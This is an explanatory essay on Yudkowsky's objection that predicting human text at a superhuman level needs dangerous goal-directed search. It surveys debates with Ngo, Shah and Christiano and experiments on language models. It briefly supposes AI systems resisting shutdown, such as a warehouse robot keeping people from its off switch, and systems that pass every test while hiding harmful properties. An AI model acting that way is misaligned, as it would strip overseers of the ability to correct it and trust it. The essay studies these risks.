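# Yudkowsky's objection that imitating humans at a superhuman level needs dangerous internal search

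## The hope that imitation is safe, and the outline of the objection

Some researchers hope that an AI which only predicts or imitates people would be safe, because it would do only what people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this hope is mistaken. To predict a scientist's work well, he argues, a network would have to do some of the scientist's goal-directed reasoning itself, and he thinks such reasoning is dangerous inside a machine that nobody understands. The question matters for real systems because large language models are first trained to predict human text.

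Cohen and Hutter make the strongest case for this hope in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a poor imitation of a person in both respects, and easy to tell from one. A very advanced imitation learner, meaning a system trained to act as a human demonstrator would, will probably imitate well, so it will probably not do this.

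They also put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts disaster. Training pushes such a system towards being indistinguishable from humans, which they consider a safe target, so they say a critic must explain carefully every step by which the push goes wrong. Cohen and Hutter do think that long-term planning agents trained for competence rather than likeness to humans threaten extinction, and they want regulators to restrict such agents.

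The premise about history is weaker evidence for safety than it first seems. Nobody has taken control of humanity partly because nobody could, and history offers no case of a person who had that power and declined to use it. Cohen and Hutter can answer that a good imitation copies human limits along with human tastes, so a system that imitates a chemist well will make a chemist's mistakes. That is a fair answer about outputs, but Yudkowsky's objection is about the machinery that produces them. Machinery that can reproduce any chemist on demand might be capable of much more than chemists are.

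### Prediction, imitation and reward

Language models learn by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or part of one. The network reads some text and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its penalty, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "the kettle began to" and the next word is "boil", a model that gave "boil" a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of −ln 0.5, about 0.69, while a model that gave it 0.01 gets about 4.6. Training goes through an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the penalty slightly smaller. A model that has had only this training is a base model.

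Imitation learning applies the same idea to human actions of any kind. For example, a network can learn to drive from recordings of one careful driver. Given a camera image, it assigns a probability to each possible turn of the wheel, and training raises the probability of the turn the driver made. When it controls a car, it drives roughly as that person would, including habits such as braking late. Cohen and Hutter treat writing as a case of imitation learning where the action is the next word a person types.

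Reinforcement learning does not need a demonstrator to copy. The system acts and receives a score, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score. If the driving network gets a point for each minute it saves, and cutting across a petrol station saves a minute, it will tend to learn to do that, whether or not any human driver ever did. The assistants that most people use are trained with both methods. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents with a penalty for straying from a purely predictive "base policy". The hope that imitation is safe therefore fits base models better than finished products.

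Yudkowsky's objection also relies on the term "consequentialism", by which he means choosing thoughts or actions by their expected results for some goal. The term here describes a way of thinking, not the ethical theory of the same name. He explained it at length in a typed debate in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, then an AI researcher at OpenAI. The debate describes it as a search problem with candidate inputs, a function that takes each input to a result, and a second function that scores results. If f(a) is the result of action a and S is the scoring function, the search looks for an a that makes S(f(a)) high. A network does internal search when it carries out this process within its own computations, comparing candidate thoughts or plans against a goal.

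Yudkowsky's everyday example is food. A human can get food in very different environments, even when each requires different movements, so something in the person must be finding the movements that lead to a meal. Yudkowsky grants that humans contain only fragments of consequentialism, but he holds that human thinking works to the extent that it approximates the full pattern. He contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who looks around and plans, with a book of regulations. Even if the goal is simple, the world is complicated, and a rulebook that did as well as the hunter-gatherer would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that".

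Ngo was not persuaded that the concept is precise enough for Yudkowsky's use of it. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last log in the same series of debates, opens with an exchange about Ngo's request for successful advance predictions. Yudkowsky held that his theory was more like probability theory or calculus, where the sensible question is how closely a real thing approaches the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense at all. He said that hearing from Yudkowsky what the theory predicts was much like hearing from George Soros what the theory of reflexivity predicts, and that a record of impressive advance predictions would help him distinguish the two cases. Even if the abstraction makes sense, Yudkowsky's question is about particular systems, and in 2021 nobody could do much to answer it for neural networks.

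The last basic term, corrigibility, means that an AI accepts correction or shutdown even when its makers made mistakes in building it. For example, a warehouse robot that scores plans by the number of crates it shelves will rank plans that keep people away from its off switch above plans that leave the switch free, because it shelves nothing while it is off. If its designers add too many points for being off, the best plan is to provoke somebody into pressing the switch. Yudkowsky told Ngo that repeatedly failing to design an agent around a shutdown button may be the only way to see why corrigibility conflicts with the structure of things that are good at optimization. A human warehouse worker usually stops when the manager says stop, and a faithful imitation of the worker would do the same.

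### Why researchers wanted imitation

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, designed schemes that would build a capable system out of imitated human judgement. The version that Yudkowsky knew starts with a model that imitates a person thinking for at most a day. Many copies then work on a question too big for any one of them, each taking a fragment and passing messages to the others. A new model learns to imitate the group's output, copies of the new model form a more capable group, and the cycle repeats. Christiano compared this to the Go program AlphaGo, in which a look-ahead search improves on the network's own moves and the network then learns to produce the improved moves directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) counted this approach, called iterated amplification, among the major contenders.

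*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) is a critique of the scheme, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. It is more favourable to imitation than Yudkowsky's later reputation would suggest. He gave the example of a lab that wants programs to solve a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that a program solves the cube, but far harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals, and no simple training score captures this. An exact imitation of a human programmer avoids the problem, because its programs have the same properties as the human's would. He wrote that he was "pretty much okay" with handing Christiano the keys to the universe, expecting to get them back, and that an exact copy of Christiano would be equally trustworthy.

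The safety guarantee applied only to exact imitation, which Christiano was not proposing and both men thought implausible. The question was therefore how quickly safety declines as the copy gets worse. Yudkowsky answered that this depends on the kind of error. Little is lost if the copy is exactly Christiano but five IQ points duller. If the copy merely passes for human under questioning, the guarantee is gone, because it could have any harmful property that a human examiner can't detect. He thought it was "a pretty huge ask" for an imitation to preserve both intelligence and good character, including good character under the unusual strain of working in a vast bureaucracy of copies.

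Yudkowsky also thought that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. It is harder, for example, to play so much like Shusaku, the nineteenth-century Go master, that a scholar could not tell the difference than it is to beat him. If so, an AI able to imitate people faithfully is already powerful enough to be dangerous, and somebody would have to make it safe before using it to make AI safe, while a weaker AI would produce an imitation that nobody can count on to be benign. Christiano agreed that safety could not depend on perfect imitation. He was relying on other protections, chiefly a smarter overseer that could see some of the weaker model's thinking, and he wanted a design in which an imitation could be much less intelligent than the original without becoming malign.

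Christiano counted the "huge ask" passage among Yudkowsky's missed predictions in a 2022 comment on *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a post by two of Yudkowsky's MIRI colleagues, Soares and Bensinger. He wrote that progress in language modelling made the 2018 view "look much worse". In his view, inexact imitations of humans were evidently going to do useful work while broadly agreeing with people about what one ought to do, quite plausibly well before any system was powerful enough to imitate people merely as a means to some other end. He thought the good behaviour would probably survive in a bureaucracy of copies too, though he was less sure of that and called the whole issue unsettled.

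Nate Soares replied that it did not look much worse to him yet. Using evolution as an analogy, he explained why he had little confidence that a weak system's good behaviour would carry over to its stronger successors. Apes have offspring, as natural selection favours, but their human descendants did not end up caring about maximizing the number of their genes in the next generation.

Christiano has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether an AI weak enough to be safe could produce a decent, intelligent, inexact imitation of a human. The 2018 passage treated this as nearly impossible, and the success of language models has made that position hard to maintain. Their success is weaker evidence about pure imitation, because the most useful models also rely heavily on reinforcement learning. It also doesn't answer the point about human examiners, which is that a system may pass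 every test people know how to set and still have properties that none of the tests would reveal.

### The MIRI Conversations

The objection to "mere" prediction took its present shape in the MIRI Conversations, a series of debates that took place after Yudkowsky's critique and before Christiano's verdict. Ngo and Yudkowsky began debating by text on Discord on 5 September 2021, with Soares as moderator. Later participants included Christiano, Rohin Shah, Ajeya Cotra, Beth Barnes, Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn and Rob Bensinger. MIRI published the logs almost in full, with summaries and marginal comments. In them, questions go unanswered for pages and people break off to sleep. Yudkowsky conceded afterwards that he had come with points to make, whereas Ngo had questions.

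Ngo put a milder version of the hope to Yudkowsky on the first day of their discussion. He suggested that systems that learn mainly to predict the world would by default lack much of the machinery humans use to pursue goals, so they might understand the world far better than people do but be much less inclined to act on it. Yudkowsky said in a parenthetical remark that anyone who hopes to save the world with a text predictor is trying to get fully general abilities from predicting text that is itself about goal-directed reasoning, and that this does not help.

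That was too compressed to convince anyone who did not already agree. In November, during the discussion with Shah, Tallinn asked for more concrete scenarios and Yudkowsky invited prompts. Soares supplied one in which a leading lab vaguely thinks it important that its systems are "mere predictors", and ends up with a dangerous artificial general intelligence. He asked how, concretely, the predictor turns into a frightening planner without some abstract moment at which it "wakes up". Soares said he was asking for a friend, and named the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as someone who might find the scenario unintuitive.

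### The objection in three steps

Yudkowsky never set out his answer as a single proof. At the start of the first dialogue, he asked readers not to report any point in it as his "main" argument, because he fits his replies to whatever the other person doubts. The order below is a reconstruction from texts he wrote years apart.

1. Predicting humans can demand more than human ability. The 2018 critique has an early form of this, with a pocket calculator as a further example: a human is much smarter than the calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" makes the claim about text prediction in particular.

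2. Meeting that demand needs internal search. The main source is the exchange with Shah on 13 November 2021, about what a network must do inside itself to predict scientific writing. Cohen and Hutter find a forerunner in Yudkowsky's 2008 post "Dreams of Friendliness", and a compact restatement in a tweet of January 2023: whatever can simulate a human doing means-end reasoning has the ability to do means-end reasoning somewhere inside it.

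3. That search is dangerous. Here the text is a written follow-up that Yudkowsky added at the end of the log with Shah, unhappy that the series would otherwise stop on an unanswered question. It concerns the gap between the training objective, which is the quantity that training optimizes, and the goals that the trained network itself comes to pursue.

The second step could be true without the first, since a network might need internal search just to match an average engineer. But that search would be about as dangerous as an average engineer's planning, and it would be stronger than any person's only if the first step is also true. Even then, a strong search is a threat only if it is directed at a bad end and there is some way to act on its results. Most of Cohen and Hutter's rebuttals address this last part of the argument.

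## Whether predicting human text is harder than being human

The first step of the objection concerns how hard the training task is. Yudkowsky argues for it in an April 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models, which Yudkowsky treats purely as next-token predictors. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and trying to predict the next word of all the text on the internet. He then asks whether this task stops getting harder at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of that text.

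One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A person can write a line by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8,633. A predictor reads from left to right, so it must work out the primes from 8,633. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them instantly but cannot feasibly recover them from the product. Pairs of a hash and its plaintext pose a similar problem. A hash function turns text into a short string that is easy to compute and, if the function is good, practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can write a typical pair by choosing the plaintext first, but the predictor must find the particular plaintext that produced the hash. Yudkowsky does not expect a GPT to manage this for large primes, but he uses the example to argue that a predictor may need to be more intelligent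 than whatever produced the text.

Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists learn their results by running the experiment, but a predictor that has seen only the methods section of their paper has to predict them. A person may spend an hour writing lyrics for a rap battle, while the network has one pass through its layers for each token.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes making an error from predicting one. An actress who knows somebody well enough to guess their mistakes can play that person, mistakes included, without being as prone to error herself. In the example he calls perhaps the simplest, somebody who has to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". The speaker can say anything, but a mind has to solve a very hard inference problem to give "mongo" a probability of 20% after hearing the first three words and perhaps reading the speaker's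 entire social media history. Yudkowsky says that GPTs were not at this level.

Yudkowsky concludes that it is "naked mathematical truth" that predicting human text is harder than being an actual human. His examples support the claim that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, because a predictor with human ability would still have loss left to remove. He does not argue in the post that the extra ability must take the form of internal search, or that it would be dangerous. He adds only that, since the task is different from being human and harder, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

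### What a hard word is worth

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, agreed that the task does not cap ability at the human level, but he thought some of the post's reasoning was confused or wrong. He mainly objected that it ignores limits on resources. Brains and GPTs both have finite capacity and must use it where it reduces prediction error most. He thought that a mind able to assign "mongo" a 20% probability in a list of random words would be far beyond superintelligence, and that any bounded system would be wasting its effort on such lists.

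Log loss, measured in bits by taking logarithms to base 2, shows how much a model gains by predicting a rare word better. Suppose "mongo" is one token in a vocabulary of 50,000. A model that gives every token the same probability has a penalty of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, when "mongo" appears. A model that gives it 20% has a penalty of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The second model saves 13.3 bits on this token. But if such words are one token in a million, the average saving over the whole training text is about 0.000013 bits per token.

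Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, measured two publicly available models on samples of the models' training text. The model with 1.3 billion parameters had a loss of about 3.7 bits per token, and the one with 6 billion had a loss of about 3.3. The larger model's improvement was more than thirty thousand times what a model would gain from mastering made-up words. Kulveit is therefore right about "mongo", and almost any other use of the same capacity would reduce the loss more.

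The calculation is less favourable to him for other kinds of text. Working out who is writing, what they know and what they want helps predict nearly every document, and guessing "mongo" is only an extreme use of that skill. Understanding how experiments turn out helps predict a whole scientific literature. As a network grows and exhausts the easy improvements, rarer ones become the best available. Limited capacity affects the order in which a network gains abilities, and may prevent it from gaining some at all, but it gives no reason for those abilities to stop at the human level.

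Experiments with pseudorandom numbers show that networks can learn a hard inference when it greatly improves their predictions. The simplest generators multiply the last number by a constant, add another constant and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that GPT-style networks learned to predict such sequences for moduli up to 2³². *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) covers generators that also scramble their output and reveal only 8 bits of a 16-bit internal state. After seeing 512 numbers from a new sequence, one network predicted the next with over 90% accuracy, across several types of generator. Producing the next number takes a few operations, while predicting it requires inferring hidden information from the outputs, so this is a small but real case of prediction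 being harder than generation. The incentive to learn the inference was also as strong as it could be, because guessing blindly among 256 values gives a loss of 8 bits on every token.

### Whether "harder than being human" means anything

Kulveit's second complaint was about the comparison itself, because brains also learn by predicting. Part of what they do is reduce errors in predicting sensory signals, and without limits on resources, that task is as general as predicting the internet. He mentioned a friend who had analysed Large Hadron Collider data for the discovery of the Higgs particle, work that requires a human brain to model the combined results of a very large number of particle collisions. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses the same parallel to argue that we can infer little from a prediction objective about how a system thinks internally. Its example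 is a child who learns addition partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but who is then just doing arithmetic.

Kulveit called the comparison a type error, because a task has no definite difficulty until someone specifies how well it must be done. Predicting the signals from a retina well enough to live as a typical human is easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly, but that isn't informative, because nobody expects near-perfect prediction. With realistic standards, neither task is clearly harder, since humans would fail to match GPT-4 at predicting text and GPT-4 would fail at much of the human task.

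He also objected to reasoning from what a loss function would "like". People who try to predict winning lottery numbers would gain a great deal by succeeding, but this tells us almost nothing about their minds. Random human slips are as unpredictable as the lottery, but the easiest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to reproduce the process that causes it.

Christiano illustrated the same problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard encryption scheme. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a trained player that wins a third of its games, the same as random play, has learned nothing useful, and the difficulty of perfect play is irrelevant. Christiano still expected GPTs to think in ways very unlike humans and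 to become much smarter than humans in the limit. He thought AI would transform the world well before that limit, and that it was an open empirical question until then whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict people or by predicting them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering the argument that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text. A commenter had heard skilled Google engineers make this argument and had used the hash example to change their minds. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be false to say the AI's task is harder than the human's when both are done perfectly, and said he had not meant this. In a later discussion, one reader took the disputed sentence to mean only that the task leaves room to improve on human performance, as calculating digits of pi or playing chess does, and Yudkowsky confirmed that reading.

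On that reading the claim is true, and Kulveit never denied it. It is also much weaker than "harder than being human" suggests, because it holds for practically every task. Whether training produces superhuman ability depends on the network's capacity, how often the ability helps, and whether partial progress is rewarded. The encrypted game doesn't reward partial progress, because a player who has nearly broken the code wins no more often than one who hasn't started. Predicting results sections does reward it, because knowing slightly more about neurons makes a neuroscience paper slightly more predictable.

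### Evidence from prediction alone

People are bad at predicting the next token of text. Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 participants read passages of web text and guess each token before seeing it, making 18,530 guesses in all. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped, and seven people who made more than 500 guesses each still scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap came from the unfamiliar way models divide text into tokens, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. In a second experiment, people judged which of two tokens was more likely and again did worse than a small model, though probably partly because they had difficulty giving calibrated probabilities.

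This confirms that models can surpass humans at prediction, but it also shows that doing so can imply little about their other abilities. The small models still wrote less coherently than people did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' lead in prediction may come from stored general knowledge, and that they could still be poor at planning.

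Better language models used to give better estimates of how long readers spend on each word, but since about 2022 the models that predict text better have given worse estimates. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes this reversal partly to stored knowledge. A model can use stored facts, such as Elvis Presley's birth in Tupelo, and exact words from many pages earlier, so text is more predictable for it than for readers. It also has only mild trouble with sentences such as "The old man the boat", which confuse most people at first. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) likewise concludes that optimizing next-word prediction does not necessarily bring a model closer to human prediction. These findings support Yudkowsky's remark that predictors would not think like humans, although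 the differences they identify lie mostly in memory.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) directly tests his example about results sections. The researchers took 200 abstracts from recent neuroscience papers and made a second version of each with a substantially different result. The version a model predicted better counted as its choice. Models chose the original 81.4% of the time on average, against 63.4% for 171 human experts. Base models did better than versions tuned for conversation, so the ability did not come from the later training. But *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that much smaller GPT-2 models, trained from scratch on neuroscience text, also rivalled or exceeded the experts, even when they were trained on the text backwards. The results probably follow patterns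 that a network can learn from more papers than any expert has time to read, and it seems unlikely that these models were working out how brains behave.

*SciPredict* (2026) found a much smaller gap between models and human experts in predicting the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. Models were right 14–26% of the time and experts about 20%. The experts also knew which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they judged outcomes more predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were.

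### Whether a predictor can outperform its sources

Predicting what people will do better than other people can is a different ability from outperforming them at it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied the second ability using chess. They trained small networks to predict the next character in records of online games, using only games by players rated below a set limit. The networks never saw a board or the rules. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, while a network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

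The improvement depended on how the researchers used the predictions. Suppose a network learns the exact average of its players' move probabilities and picks moves at random with those probabilities. Its expected score is then the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best player's. The researchers did better by lowering the "temperature", which concentrates probability on the most likely move. If 40% of weak players find the right move and the rest are split among ten different blunders, the network now plays the right move every time, because it is in effect taking a vote. Zhang and colleagues say that this removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

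The proof is also consistent with Yudkowsky's example of the actress. A perfect predictor of weak players, when used to imitate them faithfully, plays like a weak player, no matter how much ability it needed to predict them. Weak play therefore can't show that the predictor lacks that ability, and the stronger play in this experiment has a simple explanation that doesn't require it.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues trained models on text that simulated experts wrote about invented facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. When experts wrote mostly about what they knew, the model could approach a perfect score even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts. The hardest questions required two facts, such as who Ana's teacher is and where that teacher was born,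 when no single expert knew both. The model scored 34% on these questions, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. So a predictor can exceed each of the people it learns from by combining what they know. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills, which is the case Yudkowsky's argument depends on most.

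The achievements of current AI systems can't fill this gap, because those systems have also had reinforcement learning, and their superhuman results may come from that instead of from prediction. Reinforcement learning can also affect recent base models, which are trained only to predict, because their training text contains written-out reasoning that usually comes from models that have had it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes such reasoning, which often opens with words like "Okay" or "Alright". Starting an answer with one of these words makes a base model more accurate. When the researchers replaced "Alright" with "Duck" throughout the training text, "Duck" acquired nearly the same effect.

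Models trained only on old text avoid most of this problem. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Models of this kind solved some programming problems when given a few Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at each new problem, though their training text predates digital computers. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Models with the same design trained on the modern web did far better, but the old-text models improved slowly with size.

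Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on text from 1700 to 1913. It scored 43% on a set of easy science questions, against 56% for talkie, which has a 1930 cutoff, and 77% for a smaller modern model. Both old-text models assigned lower probability to events after their cutoff than to earlier ones. This result is no evidence of foresight, but it also doesn't show that the models predict the future less well than people did, because there is no comparable measurement for people living in 1913 or 1930.

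These models are small by current standards and are trained on badly scanned pages, and some later history, including the New Deal, has leaked into talkie. One project reported that *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a version of a model trained on text from before 1900, scored 0.58 on a test of reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. But its developers had used reinforcement learning to train it for this kind of reasoning. So far, old-text models trained only to predict have made modest generalizations and no discoveries that the people who wrote their training text could not have made.

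## Whether good prediction needs goal-directed search inside the network

The old-text models can't show what a network would contain if it predicted new science well. Yudkowsky thinks such a network would have to do science internally, and that doing science means reasoning towards goals. He defended this view on 13 November 2021, in his last conversation with Shah.

### Science inside a predictor

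Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had proposed training a network by debate, in which two copies of the network argue about a question entirely in text, a human picks the better answer, and reinforcement learning strengthens the winner's behaviour. Yudkowsky doubted that such a network would ever become good at science. Shah asked him to suppose that it had, and to say what would go wrong next. Yudkowsky replied by asking what training had produced inside the network that made it good at predicting text about science. He thought that people who don't specify this can imagine the network as powerful at one moment and safe at the next.

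He then described how a person comes to write such text. A scientist thinks of hypotheses that could explain the data, notices where they fail, and adjusts them until the errors go away. Someone studying orbits before calculus existed may have to invent it to build better hypotheses. This is consequentialist reasoning, because the scientist chooses thoughts by whether they lead to a theory that fits. Yudkowsky asked whether the network contains "a little goal-oriented mind" that works the same way, or something that solves the same problems with no internal goal. He allowed that the goalless version might exist, but he doubted that anyone hoping for it had seen how it would work.

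Shah accepted that a generally intelligent predictor would reason toward goals. He checked his understanding with the example of double descent, a puzzling pattern in which a network's errors on new data fall, rise and fall again as the network grows. A researcher who wants a theory of neural networks can work backward from that goal by looking for hypotheses that would explain double descent, or forward from a promising idea by making new measurements. Shah said that a GPT-5 with general intelligence would be doing something similar. He didn't think that training a model to predict makes it safe, and he was confused by people who expected such a model to be generally intelligent and also safe because it was only making predictions. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about why the reasoning would serve a bad goal.

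Even so, they spent part of the conversation unsure whether they agreed, because "prediction" had two meanings. It can mean predicting the next token of a scientific text, which is the training objective, or working out how some part of reality behaves, which is the scientist's aim. If the text is a paper about a comet, training scores the network's probabilities for the next word, while the astronomer wants to know where the comet will be in March. Yudkowsky's claim was that training on the next word favours a network in which some internal process pursues the astronomer's goal, because knowing where the comet will be helps predict the next word. The network as a whole need not aim at a low log loss, so evidence that it has no such aim would not refute him.

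Yudkowsky compared science to multiplication, saying that a network that learns to predict text about multiplication must have learned something internally that multiplies. This is right when the network can't memorize the answers. A network could store the products of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a network that reliably gets those right is calculating. A network can't memorize the answers to new scientific questions either, because they are not in the training text.

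But multiplication doesn't require a goal. A fixed procedure gives the right answer without comparing candidate answers, and a network may not use the same procedure as people. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one pathway that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. The comparison with multiplication therefore supports the claim that the scientific work must happen somewhere, but not that it must happen by search. For that, Yudkowsky's argument also needs the claim that science has no fixed procedure, so that something has to propose hypotheses and choose between them.

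Shah expected this machinery to develop gradually, with a network's rules of thumb becoming less shallow until they produced the kind of plans that Yudkowsky calls consequentialist. He took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. When Yudkowsky pressed him to say what the network would contain, Shah suggested a belief in a world outside the text, a sense that much of the text makes true or false claims about that world, and ways of deriving new claims from accepted ones, including claims about which actions best serve a goal. Yudkowsky replied that this was a lot for training to find by chance. If Shah is right, there may be no point at which a network starts to search, and the useful question is how much it searches and how far ahead.

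### Choosing which thoughts to think

A 2016 forum discussion had already considered the view, held by some MIRI researchers, that nobody could build a good predictor of people without first understanding goal-directed reasoning. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, set out an argument for this view that resembles what Cohen and Hutter call Yudkowsky's Attention Director Argument.

Taylor's argument is about how a predictor uses limited computing power. Suppose a person answers a complex maths question by breaking it into parts. A system that has to predict the answer might also need to break the question into parts, and if it chooses unhelpful parts, it will fail unless it has an enormous amount of hardware. Choosing thoughts by how much they will help is a form of planning. Taylor argued that once the system predicts the person well, its planning is at least as competent as the person's, though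 its intermediate steps may differ.

She thought the argument was clear for predicting a person who thinks for two weeks, but less clear for predicting one who thinks for a minute, because recognizing shallow patterns might be enough. A weather predictor may also have to choose which computations to run, such as simulating the clouds over an important region. She expected primitive planning to be enough for decent weather forecasts but not for predicting somebody who does original research for more than an hour. She was not confident that the whole argument worked.

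Christiano agreed with much of Yudkowsky's objection. He thought that a predictor would probably contain some goal-directed reasoning even if its makers had not built any in, and that they would not understand this reasoning because a blind search through possible programs had produced it. He disagreed with MIRI about what this meant for research. Another participant argued that a system can predict planners without a hand-built ability to plan, just as it can predict the weather without a hand-built weather ability. Taylor accepted that a network could learn to plan without anybody understanding how. By the end, nobody in the discussion argued that a good predictor of long human thought would do no planning at all.

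A standard language model makes a single pass through its layers for each token, so a network with 100 layers can carry out only about 100 steps in sequence before it must produce a word, even if the person being imitated thought about that word for a month. Shah responded to this difficulty by suggesting that researchers might find a way to let networks compute for longer on hard problems, or that a gigantic network could do all the thinking in successive layers and leave most of them idle on easy words.

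MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edited version of a list of reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky published in 2022, also says that words expose only part of the surface of human thought. A physicist might write "by symmetry, the middle term vanishes" after an afternoon of failed attempts, but the sentence records none of them, and a network can't copy a process that is missing from its training text. Yudkowsky concludes that training on human words alone probably can't produce a powerful system, unless the system is strong enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". In that case, it would no longer work by imitating human thought.

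### Copying the written steps

The argument about hidden thought is strongest for polished papers. People also write out their working, in textbooks, forum answers and laboratory notes. Christiano's comment on Yudkowsky's 2023 post explains how a model could learn to write such steps and reach good conclusions because each step helps it produce the next. Its ability would then result from predicting people. In Yudkowsky's account, the model predicts people well because it can already solve their problems.

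Christiano proposed comparing two ways of getting a model to forecast how a news story will turn out. One is to ask it directly, and the other is to ask it to predict what a person would write while thinking the question through step by step. If the imitated reasoning gives the better forecast, a significant part of the model's ability depends on copying human steps. He thought each method was better in some ways, because models have a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack. But he thought having models imitate human steps was the most useful approach for most economically important tasks. He agreed that a model near the limit of perfect prediction would hardly need those steps.

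The experiment by Abreu and colleagues with invented facts showed that weaker models benefit from writing out their reasoning steps. Stronger models may need this less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

Reinforcement learning also makes the test harder to interpret, because it can strengthen written steps that no person would write. A written chain of reasoning can itself be a search, in which the model proposes an idea, checks it and tries another. Christiano's reply is therefore mainly about where the search takes place. A person can read a written search, unlike the hidden process Yudkowsky described, at least while the writing reflects what the model is doing.

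### Whether the concept can be tested

These conclusions all depend on "consequentialism" being a precise enough idea, which Ngo doubted. He compared it to the theory of self-organization and Soros's theory of reflexivity, which he thought were too loosely defined to make reliable predictions outside very special cases. He gave applying evolutionary theory to culture as an example of how even a good abstraction can mislead people in a new subject. He likened his request for advance predictions to asking people to bet on their beliefs. After the debates, Ngo said he had moved about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of arguments about how hard it would be to coordinate. He didn't find Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but he thought Yudkowsky relied on them too heavily.

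Yudkowsky came closer to a usable definition in a later conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, who asked whether GPT-2, an early language model, had the goal of imitating text. Yudkowsky replied that a blender can be very good at blending apples without having that goal. He would start to suspect one if the blender spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter and got hold of apples, and did this in several different houses. A system's behavior suggests a goal when it reaches much the same result from different starting points, in a way that would be unlikely unless something were finding the route. By this standard, he thought GPT-2 was probably far less consequentialist than a human, and AlphaGo was consequentialist only about Go.

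This answers part of Ngo's complaint because it suggests an experiment in which researchers change the result that a network seems to be heading for and check whether it finds a suitable way to reach the new one.

### Evidence from inside networks

Anthropic's 2025 study did almost exactly this with rhymes. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". They found activity representing "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", inside the model before it had written any of the second line. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it usually wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", although this spoiled the rhyme.

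The network represented two candidate endings and built a sentence to reach one of them, so this is a small example of internal search. The plan covered one line of verse, about seven words. The evidence also comes from a finished assistant, whose training included more than prediction.

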